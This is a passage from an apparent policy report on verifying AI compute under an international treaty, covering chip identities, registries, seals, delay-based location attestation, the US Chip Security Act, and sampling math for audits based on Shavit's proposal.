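With unrestricted growth, the missing chips become a trivial share of the world's compute within three years. Nearly all of that decline comes from growth, since wear removes only about a third of the missing chips. A treaty that limits chip production would therefore prevent most of the decline.

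The last column covers dangers that depend on reaching a fixed capability. It uses Rahman's figure of 50% a year for software progress under a strict treaty. At that rate, the surviving chips could do the work of 638,000 of today's H100e after three years, so the missing stock becomes more dangerous even as it wears out. Software progress would have to fall below about 17% a year to prevent this.

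A hidden stock might also last longer than the model assumes. Commercial owners have a financial reason to replace working chips with newer ones that do the same job using less electricity. A secret project that can't buy new chips would keep the old ones running and could take parts from broken servers to repair others.

Growth in the world's compute gives governments a reason to start recording chips before they have a treaty. If makers registered every new chip from today and the world's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, older chips would provide only 16% of it in two years. Each year of delay adds more unregistered chips that investigators would have to trace later.

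## Can a chip carry an identity and prove where it is?

Inspectors can use a baseline only if they can tell one chip from another. Otherwise an operator could show the same 1,000 chips at two sites on different days, or keep a working chip and hand over a dead one for destruction in its place. Makers can give a chip several kinds of identity, some much harder to fake than others. If a chip can prove its identity over a network, inspectors can also learn roughly where it is without visiting.

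### From printed numbers to fingerprints

Manufacturers already print serial numbers on circuit boards and chip packages. These numbers work for warranties and for record-keeping when no one is cheating, but anyone with a label printer can copy them.

A maker can also write a number into the silicon. Chips contain tiny fuses, and the factory burns some of them in a pattern that software can read later. Nobody can mend a burnt fuse, but a cheat could burn more fuses to change the number. Makers can guard against this by storing each bit next to its opposite, so an extra burn leaves two identical bits and makes the number invalid. The weak point is then the software that reads the fuses, since a modified driver can report any number.

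A signing key solves the problem of modified drivers. The factory gives each chip a private key, a long secret number that never leaves the chip, and records a matching public key. To test the chip, an inspector sends it a random number, called a challenge. The chip combines the challenge with its private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can use it to confirm that the signature came from the right private key, but not to work out the private key itself. Replaying an old signature fails because every challenge is new. Nvidia's H100 and its successors already carry such keys, which let cloud customers check that their hardware is genuine. The key has to be in the same piece of silicon as the processor. If it were in a separate controller on the circuit board, a cheat could leave the controller behind and take the processor.

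Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might still be able to extract its key. A laboratory can open a chip and probe its circuits, or measure its power use while it signs. In 2025, academic researchers extracted signing keys from Intel server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment, in an attack they named TEE.fail. Those keys passed through ordinary memory on their way to the processor. A key burned into a GPU doesn't have to, so it may be harder to steal.

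Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its physical fingerprint instead. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike. Their transistors differ slightly in speed and power use, and their memory cells differ in whether they tend to start up as 0 or 1. In small tests, Tee and Happel's method recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

Small tests can't show how well fingerprinting would work on millions of chips. Suppose the fingerprints of two different chips match once in 10,000 comparisons. If an inspector compares a chip with the record for the identity on its label, a substitute has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. But if the inspector finds an unlabelled chip and searches 20 million records for it, about 2,000 will match by chance. Fingerprints are much better for confirming an identity than for discovering one. They also drift as chips age and change temperature,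 so the test has to allow some mismatch.

| Identity | How a cheat could copy it | How a cheat could remove or swap it | What an inspector could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed number | Print another label | Grind it off or exchange labels | Duplicate numbers and clumsy alterations, but not careful relabelling |
| Number in fuses | Modify the software that reports it, or make a chip with the same number | Damage the fuses; the number can't move to another chip | An invalid number, or one that doesn't match the label |
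| Signing key | Extract it in a laboratory | Erase it, or load a stolen key into another device | A missing or wrong signature, but not a perfect copy of the key |
| Physical fingerprint | Build something that imitates the measurements | Damage the chip until it no longer matches | A poor match with the factory record, though ageing can cause one too |

Recording all four at the factory would make cheating much harder, because a substitute would have to match every record. The signing key alone would expose crude fakes, such as the dummy equipment that allegedly fooled auditors in the Super Micro case.

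### What a chip registry would record

Shavit's 2023 proposal included a directory of chip serial numbers and owners. A treaty would need a fuller registry that lists each chip's model, rated speed, identities, owner, site, condition and past check results. The parties could then use the rated speeds to total the chips in H100-equivalents.

The registry would be only as accurate as the reports it receives. No company should be able to change an entry alone, since a false report of a chip's sale or destruction would hide the chip.

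| Event | Who reports it | What the registry should require |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Packaging plant and inspectors | One entry for each working chip, with a total that matches the plant's count |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer | Signatures from both; the seller stays responsible until the buyer confirms delivery |
| Move to another site | Owner | Dates of departure and arrival, and the numbers of any seals on the crates |
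| Repair | Owner and repair centre | The old chip's entry stays open, and its replacement has a separate entry |
| Destruction | Owner and inspectors | A check of the chip's identity, then destruction in front of witnesses or cameras |

Resale is a weak point because chips can pass through a chain of small dealers until nobody is responsible for tracking them. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. The report is about American export controls, so its candidates are the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces the controls. A treaty body could take on the same role.

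Broken chips would take up much of the registry's time. If 14% of chips fail each year, as in the earlier model of an ageing stock, a cluster of 50,000 would produce about 7,000 dead chips a year, more than the 5,000 H100s in the earlier example. A dead chip usually can't sign a challenge, so inspectors would have to rely on its markings and whatever fingerprint they could still measure. An operator could try to keep working chips by presenting relabelled scrap in their place.

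A complete registry would also reveal much about a country's AI industry, including how much compute each company has and perhaps where its armed forces keep theirs. Cryptography offers a partial solution. The state adds a long random number to each entry and puts the result through a hash, a one-way function whose output looks like random digits. It gives the other side only the hashes. Inspectors later choose some of them at random, and the state reveals the entries behind those. If the state has since altered an entry, its hash will no longer match. Serial numbers are easy to guess, so without the random number the other side could hash its guesses and look for matches. Researchers at Princeton have proposed a similar method for declarations of nuclear warheads.

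Hashing proves that the state hasn't changed its list, but not that the list was accurate or complete. A chip the state never entered has no hash, so inspectors would still need production records to find gaps. At a secret site, such as a military datacenter, the state could bring out randomly chosen chips for examination, but this would prove only that the chips exist, not where they normally run. CSET considered a similar arrangement for exports, in which owners post chips to an inspector, and found it less robust than checks over a network.

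### Tags and seals

Arms control inspectors have long used tags to identify objects and seals to show whether anyone has opened them. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each side gave every long-range missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier that the other side's inspectors could read. A plain number can be copied, so around 1990 Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed an arms control tag that is harder to copy. Technicians mix shiny mineral particles into clear resin and spread it on the object. The particles set at random angles, and an optical reader records how they reflect light from several directions. Copying the tag would require placing thousands of particles at the right angles, and peeling it off would disturb the pattern.

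The seal the IAEA has used most is a small metal cap. The agency records random marks on the cap's inner surface before issuing it. An inspector threads a wire through a container's latch and closes the cap over the ends. When an inspector brings the cap back, the agency opens it and compares the marks to detect a replacement. Other seals use a loop of optical fibres. The inspector's tool cuts some of the fibres at random, leaving a pattern of light that a camera can check on the spot.

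A broken seal shows that somebody opened a container but not what they took, and inspectors discover the break only when they return. A careful cheat may also get into the container without breaking the seal. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seal and found that one person with simple tools could defeat most of them within minutes.

Seals work best on AI hardware that nobody needs to touch. The 50,000-chip cluster would need about 19 replacements a day, so technicians would constantly be breaking seals on its racks, but a crate or a closed warehouse can stay sealed for months. Seals would therefore fill a gap in network checks, which Avellar and Grunewald say offer limited visibility during shipping and storage, before the chips are switched on. If inspectors had sealed the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, they could check a few hundred seals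 more easily than 600,000 switched-off chips.

### How delay limits distance

Location attestation uses the signing key to check where a working chip is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back. The server checks the signature and stops the clock. No signal travels faster than light, so the round trip sets a maximum distance:

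distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum, so the chip is at most

300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km

away. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The lower figure is realistic for a commercial datacenter, but a cheat could use radio links, which are nearly as fast as light in a vacuum. An inspecting party that expects a state to cheat should therefore use 1,500 km.

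The choice between the speed of light in fibre and in a vacuum can decide whether a check succeeds. The southern tip of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland at either speed. If it takes 15 milliseconds, it could be up to 1,500 km away using the fibre speed or 2,250 km away using the vacuum speed, so only the fibre figure rules out China.

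Any delay makes the chip look farther away than it is. Cables rarely run straight, busy equipment holds up messages, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the vacuum limit. An owner can also delay a reply on purpose but can't send it early, because the signature depends on a challenge that the chip hasn't yet received. A fast reply therefore proves that the key is nearby, which can confirm the chip's declared location. A slow reply proves very little, so it can't show that the chip is somewhere else.

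It would be a mistake for inspectors to subtract the usual signing time, because a cheat who can sign faster could use the time saved to hide extra distance. Cryptographers avoid this problem by having a device use a table it prepared in advance to answer a rapid series of one-bit questions, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards. A chip would need suitable hardware to do this with high precision.

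With several landmark servers, inspectors can draw a circle around each and conclude that the chip is somewhere in the overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research indicating that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. If 500 servers were spread evenly over the earth's 149 million square kilometres of land, each would serve a square about 550 km across, and no chip would be more than about 390 km from the nearest server. Real servers would be less evenly spread, but inspectors could put more around the countries that worried them.

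Satellite navigation would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that satellite signals are too weak to get through datacenter walls and are easy to fake. In another approach, which an industry expert explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, groups of machines check that their neighbours are still there. These checks show that the machines are together but not where they are, so a smuggler could move the whole group. But if inspectors had confirmed one machine's position, they could use the checks to locate the rest.

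### What a stolen key does

Location attestation locates the key, so it locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. Suppose an owner in Malaysia smuggles a chip to China and forwards the landmark server's challenges to it. The signed replies arrive late because of the extra distance. But if the owner first extracts the key and loads it into a cheap computer in Malaysia, that computer can send validly signed replies on time while the chip trains models in China, and the landmark server can't detect the substitution.

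Each chip has its own key, so the cheat has to repeat the extraction for every chip. If extraction cost $10,000 a chip, stealing 5,000 keys would cost $50 million. The chips themselves would cost $170 million at the H100's launch price of $34,000, so the theft would add about 30% to the cost of the chips. That might deter a small smuggler, but probably not a government. Stealing the maker's own records, or persuading the maker to issue extra keys, would be far worse, because a single breach could compromise every chip.

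Regular checks at random times make it impractical to truck chips out and return them before the next check. They don't protect against a stolen key, because whoever holds it can answer a check at any time. Tee and Happel's fingerprints are attractive because they address this problem, although a cheat who could predict the measurements might fake those over a network too. An inspector with trusted equipment beside the chip can be more certain.

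### CSET's assessment

CSET compared methods of finding chips by how accurate and secure they were, whether regulators could verify the results, and how easily regulators could repeat them. It concluded that location attestation run from a central system, with physical inspections to investigate leads, would be more robust and feasible than other forms of geolocation, inventory software, or inspections by video or post. Attestation is cheaper than visiting sites, and its advantage grows as owners install more chips. Its accuracy is limited but can be good enough to tell one country from another, which is mostly what export enforcement requires.

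CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Earlier estimates were more optimistic. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 30 H100s. CSET's scheme also needs inspectors, and BIS has few. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough.

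CSET expects attestation to help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs. It also warns that the method has shortcomings that limit its overall value and have received too little attention in discussions of it. CSET would let companies choose their own methods during a test period, and BIS could then require the best ones. A certified third party would run the servers so that companies with a commercial interest in the results don't check themselves.

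### What companies have deployed

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers install to monitor their GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses data from servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs, about 2% of the 4.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2025 alone. Nvidia also checks some customers' sites in person after delivery.

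Fleet Intelligence shows that large-scale monitoring is practical, but it was built for cooperative customers, and smugglers won't install it on chips they have diverted. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Delay-based checks have been demonstrated on H100s at least once, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), which argues for their wider use. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some server shipments. Those devices work while chips are in transit, when attestation doesn't, but a smuggler who finds one can throw it away.

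### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where advanced chips end up. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists location attestation through a landmark server as one option, alongside periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and other mechanisms that the Commerce Department may choose.

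The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the department up to a year after enactment to require such a mechanism on exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) thinks the deadlines are too long and criticises the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when an audit is coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the point about timing is sound.

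The bill is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote that week, and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. The tracking requirement will not be law until Congress passes the bill and the president signs it.

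The same bill would require licences for using AI chips remotely. The Commerce Department has already issued rules on remote access. They focus on south-east Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Location attestation can't enforce these rules, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it.

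### Objections and replies

The chip industry's main objection has been that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's engineers had privately said they could of course do it. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm it, so Foster is the only source for the claim. Fleet Intelligence and the H100 demonstration make it plausible, though. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that the update wouldn't be much work, since the chips already have the communication hardware.

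Older chips are harder to bring into the system. A firmware update can't give a chip a well-protected key if the hardware has no secure place to store one, and an owner who wants to hide chips won't install the update. The committee's text covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip already running abroad could stay outside the system until it moved. That would leave out most of the hundreds of thousands of H100e that smugglers have already taken to China. Inspectors could fingerprint and tag older chips, but only after finding them.

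Some datacenters have no connection to the internet, often because they handle secret work. The bill allows on-site audits for these instead. Inspectors could also bring a landmark server to the building and test the chips over a local cable, which would keep the site offline. At such short range, the test would be more useful for checking the chips' identity than their distance, but the inspectors would already know where the chips were.

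Opponents also fear that tracking will make chips less secure. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. Nvidia has campaigned against backdoors, kill switches and spyware. In Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters reply that the bill explicitly forbids these. But the passage they quote says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch, so the bill may still allow them. Supporters are more convincing when they say that attestation doesn't need access to a customer's data, since a signed reply contains an identity and a random number. The code that produces the reply could still have flaws, so outside experts should be able to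 examine it.

China has already treated the idea as a threat. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about "serious security issues" in the H20. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. If Chinese buyers believe such claims, they have another reason to prefer Huawei, and the United States could be unable to track more of China's compute. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue that tracking would help sales overall, because BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips went. That may be true in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, but it is much less likely in China, which has no wish to help enforce controls aimed at itself.

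A more basic objection is that a chip's location doesn't reveal its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious weakness for export controls, which aim to keep compute from particular users. A treaty that capped each country's chips would depend less on knowing who rents them.

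### What two rival states would need

Export enforcement doesn't need to catch every smuggled chip. If attestation catches a fifth of them and makes the rest more expensive, it is worth the money. Most owners are ordinary companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, so they will generally answer challenges, and a chip that stops responding gives investigators a lead. But a government trying to hide compute from another government has more to gain, far more money, and legal power over the companies involved.

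Ownership of the keys would be an immediate problem. Nvidia creates the keys for its own chips and is subject to American law, so China would worry that the US government could order it to issue spare keys. Cheap computers could then stand in for chips that had left a declared site. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei. A third party certified by BIS might reassure American regulators but would do little to reassure China. Each side would want to run its own landmark servers, or share control of a common set, and to examine the code that responds to them.

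A treaty would also need to locate chips more precisely than export controls do. An export inspector mostly wants to know whether a chip is in China. Under an agreement between the United States and China, millions of chips would be in China legally, and inspectors would want to know which building each was in. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Beijing shows only that the key is within 1,500 km, a range that includes Shanghai, Wuhan and Xi'an. A server inside the datacenter could narrow that to 15 km if the reply took 0.1 milliseconds. But the host government would have to allow the server in, and the chips would need hardware fast enough to answer it in that time.

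The most serious gap is that unregistered chips never receive a challenge. Export officials can accept this because they are trying to reduce smuggling, but a treaty partner is mainly concerned about the unregistered chips.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export enforcement would be a useful place to test methods for later agreements, and the registry's procedures for resale and repair would carry over with few changes. But rival states would need stronger evidence for each entry. Inspectors from both sides could measure the chips' fingerprints at the packaging plant, keep separate copies of the results and put joint seals on the crates. Neither government could then create a convincing substitute just by ordering its chipmaker to issue a new key. Both would still want to open racks occasionally and check the chips inside against the registry.

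## How many chips must inspectors check?

Inspectors can't open every rack when the registry lists tens of millions of chips. They would have to check a random sample and calculate what it shows about the rest. In the simplest audit, they would check only whether each selected chip is where its owner says it is.

Suppose a share q of the registered chips is missing, perhaps because the state has moved them to a secret site. A randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − q, and n random choices all turn out to be present with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

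P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors need 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 5,000 are missing from 10 million, the missing share is 0.05%, and they need about 6,000 checks. Dividing 3 by the missing share gives roughly the number of checks needed for 95% confidence.

The size of the stock doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 checks are as likely to expose a 1% gap among 100 million chips as among 1 million. Size matters only because a cheat who needs a fixed number of chips can take a smaller share of a larger stock.

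| Registered chips | Checks to detect 1% missing | Checks to detect 5,000 missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 299 | 60 |
| 1 million | 299 | 600 |
| 10 million | 299 | 6,000 |
| 55 million | 299 | 33,000 |

The formula allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice, which they would avoid in practice. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which proposes checking satellites for hidden nuclear warheads, compares sampling without repeats to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. Avoiding repeats noticeably reduces the number of checks only in small stocks. If 10 chips are missing from 1,000, inspectors need 258 checks instead of 299. The paper also allows for inspections that fail to recognise a warhead. Similarly, if a check exposes a substitute chip only 80% of the time, 0.8q replaces q in the formula, and the 1% case takes 373 checks.

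A clean audit means that inspectors would probably have found a gap if 5,000 chips had been missing, not that the state is 95% likely to be honest. Random checks are also poor at finding rare problems. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that if each record has a 10% chance of selection, an audit will pick at least one of fifty bad records more than 99% of the time, but if only one record is bad, the audit will pick it just 10% of the time.

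Checking many chips at a few sites would save on travel, but inspectors could miss a large gap at a site they don't visit. Suppose the 10 million chips are spread evenly over 1,000 sites and all 5,000 missing chips come from one of them. If inspectors choose 6,000 chips at random from the whole list, they have a 95% chance of finding a gap. If they choose 60 sites at random and check 100 chips at each, they make the same number of checks but have only a 6% chance of visiting the site with the missing chips.

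### Catching a forbidden training run

Shavit's 2023 design is a more ambitious audit, meant to detect whether registered chips have taken part in a forbidden training run. Each chip's firmware (its built-in software) would take snapshots of the model weights at random moments and store a hash of each snapshot. A single hash from a forbidden run could expose it, so inspectors need to check enough chips to have a good chance of finding such a hash.

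| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the training run, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | Operations one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100) |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| Tₘ | Time between rounds of inspection | 30 days |
| C | Number of chips in the stock | 10 million |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Desired chance of detection | 90% |
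| s | Chips to inspect in each round | To be calculated |

One chip can perform aT operations during the run, so the cheat needs at least H/(aT) chips, or about 3,800. A randomly chosen chip is one of these with probability H/(aTC), or 0.038%. It might not have taken a snapshot, though. Snapshots happen at random, so the chance of none in Tₘ days is e^(−fTₘ), which is 5% here, and the chance of at least one is 95%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that one inspection exposes the run:

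x = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)) ≈ 0.036%

The rest works like the simple audit, with x in place of q. Inspectors carry out T/Tₘ rounds during the run and check s chips in each, so they miss it with probability (1 − x)^(sT/Tₘ). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives Shavit's formula:

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x)] × (Tₘ/T)

In the example, s is about 6,300 chips a month, or 77,000 a year. Larger runs take far fewer checks to catch. In Shavit's table, with the same 10 million chips, catching a run as small as GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would take 2.4 million checks a year, while catching one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 6,000.

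A cheat gains little by training slowly on fewer chips. If the run in the example lasted a year, it would need only about 314 chips, but inspectors would have twelve monthly chances to find one of them. Shavit calculates that making a run up to 100 times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time, in the hope that many won't take a snapshot, raises the chance of detection because the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

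The guarantee from Shavit's formula covers only runs that reach 2H operations, twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation. The owner could have stopped before breaking the rule. To catch a run that has only just reached the limit, inspectors would have to put half the limit into the formula, which roughly doubles the number of checks. They might also find the evidence as late as a month after training ends, when the owner could already have copied the model. Stopping a run before it reaches the limit would require a still lower value of H and continuous sampling.

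### How many inspectors?

Shavit also considered a future in which the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of checks would rise to about 232,000 a year, because a cheat needs fewer chips when each one is faster. Shavit assumed that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four each working day, especially if owners brought them to a central place. That would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit concluded that an agency of about the IAEA's size could monitor runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more.

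That scenario's ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, equal 30 million H100e. The world stock probably passed that total around the middle of 2026 and is projected to reach 55 million H100e by the end of the year.

When x is small and the other values stay the same, Shavit's formula simplifies to

checks per year ≈ 2.4 × (operations the whole stock can perform in a year) / H

The number of checks therefore depends on the stock's total capacity, regardless of whether it consists of many slow chips or fewer fast ones. The next table applies the formula to three stocks, again with a 90% chance of detection. The 10 million column uses Shavit's original assumption. The largest run is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which has the highest estimated training compute in Our World in Data's dataset.

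| Training run (FLOP) | Checks a year, 10 million H100e | 20 million H100e (end of 2025) | 55 million H100e (end of 2026) | Inspectors for 55 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 760,000 | 1.5 million | 4.2 million | 4,200 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ (Shavit's example) | 77,000 | 154,000 | 425,000 | 425 |
| 10²⁶ | 7,600 | 15,000 | 42,000 | 42 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 1,500 | 3,000 | 8,400 | 9 |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ (GPT-6 Astra) | 800 | 1,600 | 4,500 | 5 |

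Shavit's conclusion barely holds for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspections would require 425 inspectors, one and a half times as many as the IAEA had, but still manageable for an international agency. The estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because Shavit assumed that chips train at their full rated speed. At 40% utilisation, a run needs 2.5 times as many chips, so 170 inspectors would be enough to catch it. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would raise that to about 340, and catching runs at the limit instead of at twice the limit would double that again to 680.

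The conclusion won't hold for long if the stock of chips keeps growing. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the number of inspectors needed would rise from 425 to 1,100 by the end of 2027. If software also improved threefold a year, so that H fell for a model of fixed ability, the workload would grow nearly eightfold a year. A treaty that froze the stock and held software progress to 50% a year would limit that growth to 1.5-fold. Rules that apply only to the largest models take far fewer inspectors to check. Even the 2026 stock needs only 42 for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

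These figures also depend on how inspectors choose chips from a mixed stock. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists about 20.7 million chips sold by late 2025, totaling 18.1 million H100e, so the average chip was slightly slower than an H100. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If every chip had the same chance of selection, a cheater could use 1,500 B200s instead of 3,800 H100s to get about the same computing power, and inspectors would be less likely to select one of them. Inspectors can remove this advantage by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed. This will matter more as chips improve. The 800,000 TPUs in Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* average 2.5 H100e each.

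### The missing logging system

Shavit's audit can't begin yet, because no AI chip has the complete logging system it requires. The firmware would have to take snapshots of the weights at unpredictable times, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights beforehand. It would also have to find the weights in memory, even though different programs store them in different places. The chip would have to refuse any firmware that lacked the logging function, including older versions. Baker and colleagues warn that states may need to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

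AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to detect whether it was training a neural network. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from logging. A cheater would use the exempt chips, and the 90% guarantee would not apply to them. Inspectors also lack a reliable way to distinguish genuine training records from forged ones.

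Sampling can help inspectors check whether the logging hardware can be trusted. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing a few randomly selected chips from the factory to confirm that they match the approved design. If the maker has put a secret flaw in every chip, q is 100%, and one sufficiently thorough test will find it. But if the maker has altered only 5,000 chips out of 10 million, inspectors again need 6,000 tests.

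A simple check that chips are present doesn't need logging, so it could start much sooner. It could also expose stolen keys, which location attestation can't detect, because inspectors would physically examine each chip in the sample. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, so inspectors would have to look for many of the others in crates and warehouses.

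### Making the choice unpredictable

Neither side should choose the sample alone. The inspected party could pick chips it knew were in place, while the inspecting party could pick chips at military sites it wanted to spy on and call the choice random. The inspected party should first commit to its registry by handing over the hashed entries. Each side would then choose a secret random number and give the other side a hash of it. After both sides reveal their numbers, a public procedure would combine them to select the entries to check. Exchanging hashes first would stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's.

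Whichever side reveals its number last could see the result first and refuse to continue if it's unfavorable. The treaty should treat such a refusal as a failed inspection. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* makes a similar assumption about selected records that their owner can't or won't reveal.

Even a random sample is useless if the state has time to prepare. In the example with 5,000 chips missing from 10 million, a sample of 6,000 would include only about three of the missing chips. The state could bring those back and leave the rest at the secret site. To prevent this, inspectors would have to either stop all movement of chips before announcing the selection, or keep the selected serial numbers secret until they reached each site and then check the chips before anyone could bring them from elsewhere.

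### Several owners, one training run

Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run, willingly or on their government's orders, which would make the run harder to detect at any one of them. Suppose one company owns 100,000 H100s and uses 3,800 of them for the run in Shavit's example. Inspectors would need about 63 checks a month at that company for a 90% chance of detecting the run. If ten companies of that size each contributed 380 chips instead, 63 checks at one company would give only a 20% chance.

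Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one large owner. In this example, inspectors would make about 630 checks a month across all ten companies, ten times as many as before, to restore the 90% chance. Pooling the owners also helps because one AI developer may rent chips from several of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, so auditing one owner at a time could split a single developer's training run across several investigations.

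An agreement between the United States and China could use a separate pool of chips for each country instead of a worldwide one, because each side would mainly worry about a secret run inside the other. If the American share of the 2026 stock is 72% and the Chinese share 10%, catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 306,000 checks a year in the United States and 42,000 in China. Chinese inspectors working in the United States would need about seven times as many checks as American inspectors in China for the same assurance, so a rule giving each side the same number of inspections would favour the United States.

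### Chips that were never on the list

Inspectors draw their sample from the registry of declared chips, so sampling cannot find a chip that was never declared. All the detection probabilities in this section therefore depend on the registry being complete.

To look for unregistered chips by sampling, inspectors need a list of places to check that doesn't come from the chips' owners. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses electricity data for this. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, and only about 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average.

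Suppose a cheat divided 5,000 H100s among 313 of those buildings, with 16 in each. If inspectors searched buildings at random and always recognised a cluster, they would need about 9,000 searches for a 95% chance of finding one. If all 5,000 chips were in one building, they would have to search 95% of the buildings for the same chance, but a site that large would be easier to find by other means, such as its power use. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, the number of inspections would be comparable to the roughly 30,000 a year carried out by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency.

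### False alarms and tolerances

Inspectors may find chips missing even if no one is cheating, because owners take time to report removing failed chips. If 14% of chips fail each year, as in the earlier model of an ageing stock, a country with 10 million chips will remove 1.4 million a year. If owners take three days to report each removal, about 11,500 entries, or 0.1% of the registry, will be out of date at any moment.

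In a sample of 6,000, inspectors would then expect to find about six innocent gaps. If the state had also diverted 5,000 chips, they would expect three more. If any gap counted as a violation, inspectors would accuse an honest state in nearly every audit. They could instead look for an unusually high number of gaps, but random variation makes six hard to distinguish from nine. To keep both the false alarm rate and the chance of missing the diversion at 5%, they would need about 54,000 checks, nine times as many. They would also have to know the normal error rate, which a cheating state could inflate by keeping careless records.

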